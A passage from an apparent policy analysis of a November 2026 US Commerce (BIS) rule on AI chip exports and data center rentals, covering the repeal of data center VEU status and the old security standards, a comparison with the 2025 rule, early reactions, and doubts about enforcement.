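BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip is not controlled. Designers in countries that need a license for AI chips have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that their products are controlled. BIS was responding partly to the risk that a Chinese company could have chips made through an intermediary abroad.

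#### The end of VEU status for data centers

According to Gayed, BIS removed the whole data center VEU program from § 748.15. Operators can therefore no longer apply for universal or national status. The repeal probably did not take approval away from any operator.

It is less clear whether the October 2024 program survives. The 2025 rule rewrote it in the same section of the regulations, so BIS would have had to restore the old version, and Gayed reports only a removal. A company in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia would therefore probably need ordinary licenses.

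Supplement No. 10 no longer applies to anyone, because VEU status for data centers and the AIA exception are both gone. Even if some of its text remained, an operator would not have to meet FedRAMP High standards, post guards, limit its output rate or check its employees' past work for foreign governments.

BIS did not replace the earlier security standards with new ones. In its summary of the new rule, BIS asks data centers to investigate their customers but does not mention physical, network or personnel security.

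| Subject | 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| License for top-class chips | Every country, with exceptions | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau and the five countries, with exceptions |
| Limits on quantity | By country, company and operator | No national limits |
| Approval of operators | Universal or national VEU | None |
| Site, network and staff security | 19 conditions | No general standard |
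| Renting to Chinese companies | Mainly restrictions on training very large models | License above 12 million TPP, except for recommenders |
| Reports | Operators counted their chips | Exporters report shipments to American companies in the five countries |
| Closed model weights | License at 10^26 operations | No license based on training operations |
| Host governments | Agreements for national VEUs | Possible penalties for tolerating evasion |

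BIS can still attach security conditions to a license, as it did in the Gulf. A Malaysian company that applies for 10,000 H100s might have to promise guards, audits or location checks, but it cannot look up the requirements in advance. Its position is roughly that of an applicant under the October 2024 program, except that it cannot get one approval for many shipments.

American companies in the five countries do not need that license, so BIS cannot use it to set conditions for them. Their data centers are the most likely to hold copies of the best American closed models. Under the 2025 rule, an American company with universal VEU status would have had to meet every requirement in Supplement No. 10 at a site in Johor. Today the site's security depends on the company, its customers and Malaysian law.

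The main remaining published requirement for physical security is in BIS's January 2026 policy on H200s, and it applies to data centers in China.

### Early reactions and doubts about enforcement

The rule pleased members of Congress who had wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the rule.

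Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. The capacity problem is serious because a rental leaves much less evidence than a shipment. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but to find an illegal rental, BIS would need contracts, ownership records and usage logs, most of which belong to private companies in other countries.

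A Chinese developer could also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated data center operators, for 7,570 chips in all, without any of them reaching the limit. It would struggle to use the chips for one large training run because the connections between sites would be slow, but it could easily run ten separate experiments or serve finished models to customers. BIS adds linked sites together, but it would have to show that the developer's own connections made ten independent businesses into linked data centers.

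BIS hopes that host governments will help. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatened them with restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. A government that depends on the American market would have good reason to investigate suspicious operators. But renting computing power to a Chinese company is legal in many countries, and their officials may have no authority to demand customer records for the United States.

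BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS must now interpret and enforce a text that, unusually, other parts of the government wrote, and operators need early answers about how to count customers, rentals and linked sites. The 90 days for existing providers end about a month after the comment period closes, so many will have to decide what to do before BIS can answer the comments. License applications are confidential, so outsiders may not learn how many operators applied, how many dropped their Chinese customers and how many carried on as before.
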